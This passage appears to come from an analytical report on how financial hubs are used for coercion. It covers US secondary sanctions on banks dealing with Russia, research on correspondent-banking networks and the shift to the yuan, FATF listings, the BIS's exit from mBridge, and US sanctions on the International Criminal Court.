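Borrowing more for Ukraine has also been difficult. At a summit that ended on 27 November, 24 of the 27 governments backed a further €45 billion loan to fund Ukraine through 2027. According to *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026), that was enough to approve the loan but not its guarantee, which requires unanimity. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia refused. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, objected that Ukraine would repay the loan only from Russian reparations, which he does not expect Russia to pay. Leaders were due to try again in mid-December. The Russian assets remained frozen, with only the interest spent, but each failure to agree on a loan makes using them more tempting.

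### The order of December 2023

By 2023 Russia was buying much of its machinery and electronics from China and paying in yuan. On 22 December that year, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorized secondary sanctions like those the US had used against banks that dealt with Iran. The order lets the Treasury close a foreign bank's US accounts, or block the bank outright, for handling a significant transaction that involves Russia's military industry. Unlike CISADA, the 2010 Iran sanctions law, it doesn't require the bank to have acted knowingly, so a bank can lose its accounts over a customer who deceived it.

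At first a bank had to work out whether a given customer supplied the Russian military. In June 2024 the Treasury extended its definition of "military-industrial base" to everyone blocked under its main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB. This made it easier for banks to tell which customers were covered, but it also increased their risk. Payments for food, medicine and energy remained largely exempt.

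Chinese banks reacted quickly. Geopolitical Futures' *Sanctions Impede Russia-China Trade, Rumors of a French Intervention in Ukraine*, citing the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that several stopped taking yuan payments from Russia within two months. They included two large banks, Ping An Bank and China Guangfa Bank, and two small ones, Kunshan Rural Commercial Bank and Shenzhen Rural Commercial Bank. Some small banks care more about Washington's reaction than Bank of Kunlun did. Kunshan and Shenzhen have many exporters, so a local bank there probably has many customers who need dollars.

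The threat slowed trade but did not stop it. China and Russia now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but Ma's *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* finds that payments still get stuck as Chinese banks tighten their checks and send money through intermediaries. Trade between the two countries nonetheless reached a record of about $245 billion in 2024.

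In July 2025 the EU adopted a method it used to condemn, barring European companies from dealing with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border. China responded the next month with similar bans on two Lithuanian banks.

### Measuring what sanctioned banks lose

In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) set out to measure how much access sanctions remove, and from whom. Newspaper lists of cautious banks do not show this. They matched licensed data on which banks hold correspondent accounts with which others, in which currency and country, against the US, EU and British sanctions lists from 2021 to 2025. Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian, with others in countries such as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar.

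The study compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones in the same country. A war or a fall in trade affects both groups, so if a gap opens between them after one group is sanctioned, the sanctions are more likely to be the cause.

The dollar network in the study is wide and very concentrated. According to a summary of the results published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90 percent have one for dollars, 88 percent for euros, 62 percent for pounds and 34 percent for yuan. Chains of dollar or euro accounts connect four to five times as many pairs of banks across borders as chains of yuan accounts do. The dollar and euro chains are also shorter, at about three hops compared with nearly four for yuan.

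To measure concentration, Matvos and Neiman used PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Imagine someone who starts at a random bank, moves to one of its correspondents at random, then to one of that bank's correspondents, and so on, occasionally starting afresh at a random bank. A bank's PageRank is the share of time this walker spends there. In the usual formula, with *N* banks,

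PageRank of bank *i* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × the sum, over every bank *j* that lists *i*, of (PageRank of *j* ÷ number of correspondents *j* lists)

where *d*, often 0.85, is the chance that the walker follows a link rather than starting afresh. A bank scores highly if many banks list it, and more highly still if those banks are themselves central.

In a toy network of five banks, four small banks each list only a hub, and the hub lists all four. With *d* at 0.85, the hub scores about 48 percent and each small bank about 13 percent. In the real dollar network, which has thousands of banks, the top ten hold 77 percent of all PageRank, compared with 51 percent in the euro network and 52 percent in the yuan network. The 77 percent means that somebody moving from account to account in the dollar system keeps ending up at the same few banks, most of them within reach of governments that impose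 sanctions. It is not those banks' share of dollar payments, because the scores describe accounts rather than sums of money.

Sanctioned banks lost most of their direct access to the main Western currencies.

| Share of banks with a correspondent in the currency | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

The dollar accounts that sanctioned banks kept were with correspondents less central to the network. Before the sanctions, the PageRank scores of a typical target's dollar correspondents, which measure how central they are, added up to about 12 percent of the network's total. Afterwards they added up to about 3 percent, mainly because the big US banks had left. Among sanctioned banks that could still reach dollars, the number of hops to banks in their five main trading partners typically rose by about a third.

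The institute's summary gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser company selling to a buyer in Azerbaijan. Before sanctions, the payment takes the same kind of route as the Nairobi shop's, in three hops, with JPMorgan acting for the buyer's bank and Citibank for the seller's. If the US government sanctions the seller's bank, Citibank will probably stop serving it, and the dollars must then come through banks outside the United States. Each extra bank runs its own checks, needs money on deposit in advance and might fail before it pays. No step has the finality of a Fedwire payment, because the Federal Reserve is no longer in the middle.

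US sanctions also led banks to lose their dollar accounts in Europe and Asia, which American law does not directly control. More surprisingly, sanctioned banks lost correspondent banks for yuan and, to a lesser degree, for roubles. This finding fits the reports about Ping An and the others, and it is better evidence because it does not depend on which banks a newspaper asked.

The 28 percent covers only banks that still report at least one correspondent. It excludes banks that lost every account and report none, which makes access look better than it is. But a sanctioned bank and its remaining partners have good reason not to disclose their relationship, which makes access look worse than it is. It is not obvious which error is larger. It is also hard to separate the effects of American and European power in these figures, because the United States, the EU and Britain often sanctioned the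 same banks.

### De-risking and the turn to yuan

Matvos and Neiman found that when some banks in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia were sanctioned, unsanctioned banks there also lost access to dollars, euros and pounds, and lost direct accounts most of all. In principle, those banks could have limited the harm to the country as a whole by taking on the sanctioned banks' customers and opening more accounts abroad to handle the extra business. They probably lost access because of de-risking, as foreign banks worried about secondary sanctions, about who might be sanctioned next, or about the cost of checking.

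The unsanctioned banks in those four countries were also hurt, so the study's main comparison, between sanctioned and unsanctioned banks, understates the effect of the sanctions.

The unsanctioned banks turned to other currencies, especially the yuan. Matvos and Neiman looked for the currency that linked each pair of banks through the shortest chain of accounts. In 2021 the dollar or the euro gave banks in Belarus the shortest route to more than 80 percent of financial institutions abroad, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar and the euro together accounted for less than half of the shortest routes, while the yuan accounted for about 20 percent, more than the dollar alone. All four countries moved in this direction, and the shift remains after accounting for growing trade with China.

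Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025, and the shares of the dollar and the euro were stable.

### What banks did after 2014

Russia had already faced milder sanctions after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025), in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, study foreign banks' lending to Russia between then and 2021. The dollar's share of what Russian borrowers owed these banks fell from about 65 percent to 25 percent, while the euro's share rose from about 20 percent to 45 percent.

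This seems odd at first, because the sanctions did not favour any currency. The United States and the EU had both barred new long-term finance for nearly the same big Russian banks and energy and defence companies. They did not freeze those companies' assets, and lending to most other Russian firms stayed legal.

Garofalo and colleagues attribute the difference between dollar and euro lending to the role of US correspondent banks. Suppose a Chinese bank lends dollars to a Russian company that is not under sanctions. Every interest payment over the life of the loan has to pass through a US correspondent bank, which faces penalties if the borrower turns out to have a sanctioned owner and may decide to stop handling Russian payments. The lender could then go unpaid even though the borrower has the money and wants to pay. A euro loan carries less of this risk, because using the euro does not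 by itself bring two non-EU parties under EU law. Bankers were already aware of the danger of US penalties when the main sanctions came in July 2014, because BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions only weeks earlier.

Company accounts show that the rise in Russian companies' euro debt came entirely from firms that were not under sanctions. This is evidence against the idea that companies switched to euros to avoid the sanctions, because the sanctioned firms should then have switched first.

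They then use confidential data on all banks in the UK, including branches of foreign banks. Banks whose parent company was in a sanctioning country cut their lending to Russia by about 50 percent relative to other banks. But both groups moved away from the dollar, with their euro claims on Russia growing by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 relative to their dollar claims and no statistically significant difference between the groups. Banks from countries that had imposed no sanctions had little to fear from their own governments, so their move away from the dollar suggests that the payment system was the cause.

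The last test uses the prices of syndicated loans, which several banks make together. After 2014 the same Russian borrower paid about 0.55 percentage points more for a dollar loan than for a comparable euro loan, while the volume of euro loans rose by about 95 percent relative to dollar loans. This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it suggests that the change came from banks' reluctance to lend in dollars rather than from borrowers. Russia's government was encouraging companies to give up the dollar during these years, but extra demand for euros from borrowers should have made euro loans more expensive relative to dollar loans, not cheaper.

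Garofalo and colleagues use the changes in price and volume to estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 3 to 5. This means that when euro loans become 1 percent cheaper relative to dollar loans, euro lending rises by 3 to 5 percent relative to dollar lending. Banks and borrowers evidently found it fairly easy to switch currencies.

The switch reduced Washington's influence. Garofalo and colleagues count a claim as controlled by the US-led coalition if the lender is a coalition bank or the loan is in dollars. By that measure, the coalition controlled nearly all foreign bank claims on Russia before 2014 and about 74 percent at the end of 2021. Much of that 74 percent was lending by European banks in euros, which Washington could restrict only with the European help it got in 2022.

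### How both findings can hold

Garofalo and colleagues find that the dollar's share collapsed in Russia, while Matvos and Neiman find that the dollar's position overall is almost unchanged. The results differ mostly because the studies describe different places. Matvos and Neiman also find a sharp move away from the dollar in Russia and the three other heavily sanctioned countries, with stability only outside them. Those four countries are a small part of the world's banking, so even a large change there barely affects the global figure.

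The studies also measure different things, and the currencies of loans can change a good deal before the network of accounts does. A bank can make its next Russian loan in euros and still keep its dollar account in New York, which it needs for other customers.

Russia's choice of replacement currency depended on who was imposing the sanctions. After 2014 the euro was a convenient alternative to the dollar, since the EU claimed less power over foreigners' payments than the United States did. After 2022 the EU was also shutting out Russian banks, and the yuan was the main large currency left.

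Banks that had been lending to Russia before 2014 later made more of their loans to other countries in euros too, mainly to those less aligned with the West. Matvos and Neiman's average for the rest of the world is near zero, but it could hide a similar shift in a few countries that worry about being sanctioned next.

### CIPS

A country that wants to pay in yuan will usually depend on the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China launched in 2015 under its central bank's supervision. CIPS settles payments as well as carrying messages about them, so it is closer to CHIPS, the private dollar system in New York, than to SWIFT, although news reports often call it China's answer to SWIFT.

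Suppose a Russian importer owes a factory in Shenzhen one million yuan. The importer's bank is an indirect participant in CIPS, so it has to send the payment through a direct participant, here a Chinese bank where it keeps an account.

1. The Russian bank tells the Chinese bank to pay. It can send this message through CIPS if it has the connection, but many foreign banks use SWIFT.
2. The Chinese bank takes one million yuan off the Russian bank's account.
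3. The Chinese bank pays the factory's bank through CIPS, which moves the money between the two banks' balances.
4. The factory's bank credits the factory.

SWIFT matters only at step 1. According to a widely repeated estimate from around 2022, about 80 percent of CIPS payments still relied on SWIFT messages at some point. The estimate is dated and unofficial, and the share may well have fallen, since banks cut off from SWIFT have had strong reason to connect to CIPS directly.

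CIPS had 1,341 participants in June 2022, according to *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence*. By 2025 it had about 1,700, still far fewer than SWIFT. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (some $24 trillion) in 2024, roughly what CHIPS moves in two and a half weeks.

Even if CIPS stopped using SWIFT messages entirely, step 2 would still need a Chinese bank willing to hold the Russian bank's account. Payments got stuck at this step after December 2023. The messages could get through and the yuan were outside American jurisdiction, but the Chinese banks had their own dollar business to protect. If a Chinese bank is willing, the payment passes through a system under Beijing's authority, so a country that moves its trade from dollars to yuan gives China much the same power to watch and block its payments that the United States had before.

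## International institutions as instruments and targets: FATF, the BIS and the International Criminal Court

Whichever currency a country pays in, some government has authority over the system that settles the payment. Governments have also used some international bodies against other countries. Central bankers and regulators have met in such bodies for decades to agree on how much capital banks should hold and how to detect dirty money, and they usually describe this work as technical. The bodies have also shut out a member whose government had become a liability to them. Since 2025 the United States has used sanctions against the International Criminal Court.

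### How FATF's lists put pressure on countries

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It later added standards against financing terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its recommendations. No treaty makes the recommendations binding, and FATF cannot fine anyone. In 1992 it could not get SWIFT to show it payment records.

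FATF's power comes from two lists. Officials from other countries evaluate each country's laws and how well they work. A country that does badly has about a year to improve before FATF can put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and agree a plan of reforms with it. The "black list" is for the worst cases. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a notice from the US Treasury's FinCEN, reports that in October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Iran, North Korea and Burma remained on the black list. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to make extra checks on business with Burma.

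Suppose FATF grey-lists a country, and a bank in Frankfurt holds a correspondent account for a bank there.

1. Regulators pass on the news. FinCEN tells US banks to consider FATF's position when they review their risks. The EU usually copies FATF's choices onto a list of its own, which legally obliges European banks to make extra checks.
2. The Frankfurt bank raises its risk score for the country and asks for more documents with each payment.
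3. The checks cost money. If they cost more than the account earns, the Frankfurt bank raises its fees or closes the account.
4. Banks and importers in the listed country complain to their government, which passes the laws FATF wants.

FATF's lists therefore have some legal force because governments copy them, but nobody orders the Frankfurt bank to close the account in step 3. FATF can get banks to drop a country's customers just by making them more expensive to serve, whereas the US Treasury had to threaten banks to get them out of Iran.

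Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that countries listed by FATF criminalized terrorist financing to its standard faster than unlisted countries did. FATF officials also visit listed countries and tell them which laws to pass, so the reforms might owe more to diplomacy than to pressure from banks. But Morse also found that the lists had more effect on countries more exposed to international markets, which is what one would expect if banks and investors were applying the pressure. The study measures whether countries passed laws, which they may not enforce.

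Direct evidence on money is more mixed. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used SWIFT's own data in 2016 and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. If foreign banks had been closing accounts on a large scale, payments in both directions should have fallen. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. The list may not account for all of this very large effect, because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors.

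Governments lobby over the lists because they know that being listed does harm. FATF kept Pakistan on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept it there. He had an incentive to overstate India's role, and Pakistan did have real gaps in its laws, which it later closed, but India's lobbying may still have mattered. The criteria determine which countries FATF can list, and member governments then argue over which ones it does list and how soon to remove them. A government that wins the argument gets banks around the world to put pressure on its rival without imposing any sanctions itself.

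### Russia: suspended in 2023, never blacklisted

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly one year after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023), FATF had never suspended a member before. It suspended Russia over the war, which it condemned as illegal and unprovoked and considered contrary to its core principles (FATF, 2023), and not for failing an evaluation.

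Russia lost its place in FATF's meetings and decisions, but it still has to apply the standards and, as Orrick notes, pay its dues. It also remained in the Eurasian Group, FATF's regional body for Russia and its neighbours. EAG (2023), the group's summary of the FATF meeting, reported that Russia had been suspended and that the black list had not changed.

Ukraine asked FATF several times to blacklist Russia. A year after suspending Russia's membership, FATF (2024) warned of Russia's growing financial ties to countries under countermeasures, of the financing of weapons proliferation, and of ransomware attacks, and called on all jurisdictions to stay vigilant. The black list exists to deal with risks of this kind, but Russia was still not on it in October 2026.

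The difference in the effect on other countries probably explains most of why FATF suspended Russia but did not blacklist it. Suspension took away Russia's seat, while blacklisting would have led banks in India, China and the Gulf to delay or refuse payments for oil and goods that their own countries wanted to trade. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russian officials had warned India of damage to cooperation in defence and energy if it did not help prevent a listing.

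FATF could also defend its choice on technical grounds, since its criteria measure how well a country controls illicit money, and its evaluators had given Russia fairly good marks in 2019. But those criteria alone would have given it no reason to suspend Russia either.

In December 2025 the European Commission, without waiting for consensus, put Russia on the EU's own list of high-risk countries, which obliges European banks to check Russian business more closely. Daily News' *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), an item in a Ukrainian outlet's partner section, reports that European banks are increasingly blocking the accounts of people with Russian passports. The source is weak, but the behaviour would fit the de-risking that followed other listings.

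### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks. It takes deposits from them, hosts their meetings and pays for much of the research behind financial regulation. Governments founded it in 1930 for a political purpose, to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War, although it has a reputation as a highly technical institution.

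In March 1939, after German troops had occupied Prague, the BIS received an order in the name of the Czechoslovak central bank to move about 23 tonnes of gold from a BIS account at the Bank of England to an account used by Germany's Reichsbank. The BIS carried out the order because it was formally valid, although the Czechoslovak directors had given it under duress. The BIS had helped Germany by following ordinary banking rules, and it was nearly closed as a result. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the post-war monetary system, called for it to be wound up.

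In March 2022 the BIS made the opposite choice and cut the Russian central bank off from its services, meetings and other activities, saying it would not let anyone use it to get around sanctions. The Russian central bank kept its shares in the BIS.

The BIS had more freedom than SWIFT to refuse to exclude Russia, because its founding treaty and an agreement with Switzerland give it wide legal immunities. But it had strong reasons of its own to exclude Russia. It invests its depositors' money in dollars, euros and other currencies, so it needs banks and markets in the countries that had just frozen Russia's reserves. Those countries' central banks are also among its most important members, and they might have taken their deposits elsewhere if the BIS had let Russia move money through it.

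### mBridge

Work on the mBridge payment system forced the BIS to make a less obvious decision. The BIS's innovation centre in Hong Kong developed it from 2021 with the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and with Hong Kong's monetary authority. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024. Each central bank issues a digital version of its currency on a ledger they run jointly.

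Suppose an importer in Bangkok owes a supplier in Dubai some dirhams.

1. The importer's bank exchanges ordinary baht for digital baht, which Thailand's central bank issues on the ledger.
2. The bank swaps the digital baht for digital dirhams with another bank on the ledger.
3. It sends the dirhams to the supplier's bank. The ledger records the change within seconds, and the payment is final.

Payments on mBridge, a platform the BIS helped develop, need no SWIFT message and no correspondent bank in New York. In a 2022 trial, 20 commercial banks used it to make payments and currency trades worth about $22 million.

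On 31 October 2024, the BIS's general manager, Agustín Carstens, announced that the BIS was leaving mBridge. He described this as a graduation, saying that after four years the partners could carry on by themselves and that the BIS was not leaving because of failure or politics. He also said that mBridge had not been built for the BRICS, the group that includes Russia and China, and that the BIS could not work with countries under sanctions.

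The announcement came a week after a BRICS summit in Russia, where President Putin had promoted payment systems beyond Western reach. Days before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported that the BIS was considering closing mBridge. The official explanation has some basis, since the BIS's innovation centres build prototypes and are not meant to run payment systems permanently. But mBridge had only become a basic working product that June, when the BIS was still inviting companies to help develop it. The project would probably have been handed over eventually, but the timing was probably due to worry about sanctions.

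Russia had never taken part in mBridge. The worry was that the partners might later admit a sanctioned bank to the ledger, or that Russia might copy the design. Either would embarrass the BIS, which had cut Russia off two years earlier.

Leaving protected the BIS from that embarrassment, but it lost any say over who joins. mBridge continued without it, and in January 2026 the Atlantic Council put the project's total payments at around $55 billion, about 95 percent of them in China's digital yuan. That is far less than CHIPS handles, but thousands of times the volume of the 2022 trial. The BIS has meanwhile worked on Agorá, which also tests payments on a shared ledger and includes central banks from the euro area, Britain, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States, but not China. Central bankers are therefore working on similar technology in two separate groups, and for a few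 years the BIS took part in both.

### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

Russia is also a member of two bodies that write rules for banks and markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Neither announced that it was expelling Russia.

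In practice the BIS had already settled much of the matter for the Basel Committee. The committee has its secretariat at the BIS and normally meets there, so a central bank barred from BIS meetings can hardly take part. The Financial Stability Board also has its offices at the BIS, but its membership follows that of the G20, where China, Indonesia and others refused to exclude Russia. The Board meets in private, and it is harder to tell how much Russian officials have taken part since 2022.

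The technical work continued. In December 2022 the Basel Committee agreed on its first global standard for banks that hold cryptocurrencies. The Financial Stability Board has continued a G20 programme to make cross-border payments faster and cheaper. Chinese and American officials still sit on both bodies despite trade wars and export controls. Russia's rules for its banks still draw on the Basel standards.

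Work on bank capital rules is the best evidence for depoliticization in the financial record. These rules impose roughly the same requirements on every country, and each country gains if the others' banks are sound, so rivals can keep working on them together. The political disputes were over who could attend and who could use the payment systems. The content of the rules isn't fully separate from politics either, because countries argue hard over rules that would cost their own banks money, but this is ordinary bargaining, and no country is shut out for losing.

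### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has 125 member states, but the United States, Israel and Russia are not members. The first Trump administration sanctioned two ICC officials in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions the next year.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Three months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14203. The order, as quoted by The Hill, covers foreigners who have "directly engaged" in an ICC effort to investigate or prosecute a protected person without the consent of that person's country. Protected persons include Americans and citizens of certain allies.

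| Date | Sanctioned under the order |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories |
| August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
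| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

Gore-Langton (2026), in *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court*, counts 13 current and former staff sanctioned before the October listing. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a specialist blog post, gives the State Department's figure of 17, which also includes Albanese and the three groups.

On 15 December 2025 the ICC ruled against an appeal by Israel. Three days later, in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, Rubio (2025) announced sanctions on two judges and cited their votes in that ruling.

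The legal dispute is over whether the court can try Americans without US consent. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller explains that the United States objects to such trials because it sees the court as an international mechanism it never agreed to. The court's treaty gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Weller finds the court's side persuasive on this point. He reasons that any state may try a foreigner for atrocities, so states should be able to pool that power in a court.

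The United States objects to the International Criminal Court's claim of jurisdiction over Americans for what they did in other countries. Yet it has fined foreigners for trade between other countries because the payments cleared in New York, and its critics also say they never consented to its jurisdiction.

### What the judges lost

The order forbids Americans and American companies to provide services to anyone on the list, which disrupts the daily lives of sanctioned judges in The Hague. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it because of the sanctions. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards, that e-books she had bought disappeared from her device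 and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

A card from a European bank can fail too, because the payment usually runs over Visa's or Mastercard's network, and both companies are American. These networks are hubs in the same sense as dollar clearing, and a judge depends on them for everyday purchases even when none of the payments are in dollars.

Those companies were doing what US law required. Guillou said that some European banks went further and also closed sanctioned officials' accounts, although a bank in Paris or Amsterdam that handles a judge's salary in euros breaks no US rule if no American takes part. One reason, noted in The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane*, is that almost all banks with international business have close ties to the American financial system. Washington can also sanction foreigners who help someone on the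 list, so these banks faced the same choice as those with a few Iranian clients.

E-mail was another weak point. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never cut off services to the court as a whole. To prepare for worse, the court paid staff several months of salary in advance and looked for European suppliers, and by September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), from the Russian trade press, reports that the court had decided to give up every system owned by a company under US jurisdiction.

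Moving to European suppliers did not solve the problem. That same month, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, had given up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court. European companies had stayed away from INSTEX for the same fear of sanctions.

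Fear of sanctions has also spread to organisations that supply the court with evidence. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that at least 20 of 100 non-profit organisations surveyed by the Dutch platform Investico and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. The true number could be higher, because organisations that have stopped cooperating may prefer not to admit it. Some of those surveyed are American and face penalties at home if they help a sanctioned official, so not all of the withdrawal is excessive caution.

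### The listing of the court itself

In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to disable the International Criminal Court "brick by brick, if necessary", according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 9 October he added the court to the sanctions list. He said the United States would cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to operate.

OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026), the notice that listed the court, came with four general licences, which soften the sanctions by giving standing permission for some activities they would otherwise forbid. One covers certain transactions with the court, and the others cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) describes a six-month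 period for winding down business with the court, which would end around April 2027.

The software licence, which has no end date, lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays a Dutch newspaper. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that such exemptions are common where they suit American economic and security interests. American companies had this permission a few weeks after a Dutch company stopped serving the court.

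The delay gives Washington time to bargain. Weller quotes Rubio's ultimatum: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." A court that had already lost its bank accounts would have less reason to negotiate. The accounts would also be hard to restore if banks were as wary as they were after the Banco Delta Asia affair.

Opponents are fighting the sanctions in American courts. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the judges are suing to overturn both their own listings and the executive order. Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organisations filed a separate challenge on 11 August. They have some precedent, since in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government, on free speech grounds, from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates. That kind of ruling protects Americans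 who want to work with the ICC, but it doesn't help a judge whose bank in Europe has closed her account.

### What could protect the court

European governments have condemned the sanctions but done little about them so far. The EU "deeply regrets" the listing and welcomed Washington's willingness to talk, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the chairs of five European Parliament bodies want the European Commission to go further and use the blocking statute, the law that failed to keep European companies in Iran. The Commission would add Executive Order 14203 to the list of foreign laws that EU companies may not obey.

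In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) argues that the Commission should do this before the wind-down licence expires. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort on 9 November and that the Commission gave no date.

Their hesitation is understandable. Even Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), which argues for using the statute, concedes that member states have applied it little and in different ways. Al-Haq was one of the three Palestinian groups that the United States sanctioned that September. But the court may be easier to protect than Iran was, because it needs only a bank, some software and a few dozen suppliers, whereas Iran needed thousands of companies to trade with it. A firm like ProcoliX probably has much less to lose in the United States than Total did, and a legal duty to keep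 serving the court might give it a reason, or at least an excuse, to stay.

Governments could also copy China's use of the Bank of Kunlun to pay for Iranian oil. A European state could move the court's accounts to a public bank with almost no dollar business, or ask its central bank to hold them. This would let the court keep paying salaries in euros, but the judges' cards would still run over American networks, and Washington could sanction the bank.

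The International Criminal Court's 125 member states can do little to protect it by voting, because the United States is not a member and did not need their consent to act through the court's banks and suppliers. In FATF, by contrast, a government that wants to blacklist a rival needs the other members' agreement, which countries friendly to Russia could withhold. The BIS could decide for itself that Russia's central bank had become too dangerous to keep, and that leaving mBridge was worth the loss of influence. The court had neither option and needed suppliers able to ignore US pressure, which it was still looking for when the sanctions came.

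## What the financial cases have in common, and whether coercion wears out

The table compares the sanctions on the International Criminal Court with the earlier cases. "Cost of leaving" means the cost to an ordinary user of giving up the hub.

| Case | Hub | Who had jurisdiction | Information or access | Whose consent | Cost of leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking terrorist money, from 2001 | SWIFT | The US over the copy in Virginia, the EU over SWIFT itself | Information | Nobody's at first, the EU's since 2010 | Very high | Europe accepted the programme and uses it heavily |
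| Banco Delta Asia, 2005 | Dollar clearing | US | Access | Nobody's | Very high | A bank run; banks elsewhere dropped North Korea |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Dollar clearing | US | Access, as a threat behind the prosecution | Nobody's | Very high | A guilty plea and $8.97 billion |
| Iran, 2012 | SWIFT | EU | Access | EU governments' | High | A nuclear deal in 2015, for several reasons |
| Iran, 2018 | SWIFT, through its members' need for dollars | The EU over SWIFT, the US over dollar accounts | Access | Nobody's in practice | Very high | SWIFT complied; Iran enriched more uranium |
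| Russia, from 2022 | SWIFT, dollar clearing, Euroclear | EU and US | Access | All EU governments' for the EU's measures | High, but lower as yuan channels grew | Trade slowed and changed currency; Russia did not withdraw |
| Russia in FATF, from 2023 | FATF's lists | The members together | Access | All members' | High | Suspension, but no blacklisting |
| Iran, 2026 | Dollar clearing | US | Both | Nobody's | Very high for large banks, near zero for Bank of Kunlun | Unsettled; the Treasury has spared large Chinese banks |
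| International Criminal Court, from 2025 | Card networks, software, banks | US | Access | Nobody's | High for the judges | Suppliers withdrew; the dispute continues |

### When governments turned a shared system to coercion

Farrell and Newman name two conditions for weaponizing interdependence: jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that can use it. Both fit the financial cases well, but they do not explain why FATF never blacklisted Russia or why Gazprombank kept its SWIFT connection for so long. Five conditions fit the cases better.

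1. Users have no good substitute for the hub. Bank of Kunlun could ignore the Treasury because it hardly needed dollars.
2. A government can give orders to the hub's operator, or can threaten something the operator's members need. The United States had no authority over SWIFT in Belgium in 2018, but SWIFT's members had accounts in New York.
3. The government has a law and an agency that let it single out one user. OFAC's list does this for payments, provided the messages carry names.
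4. Every government that has a veto agrees. Russia's friends in FATF did not.
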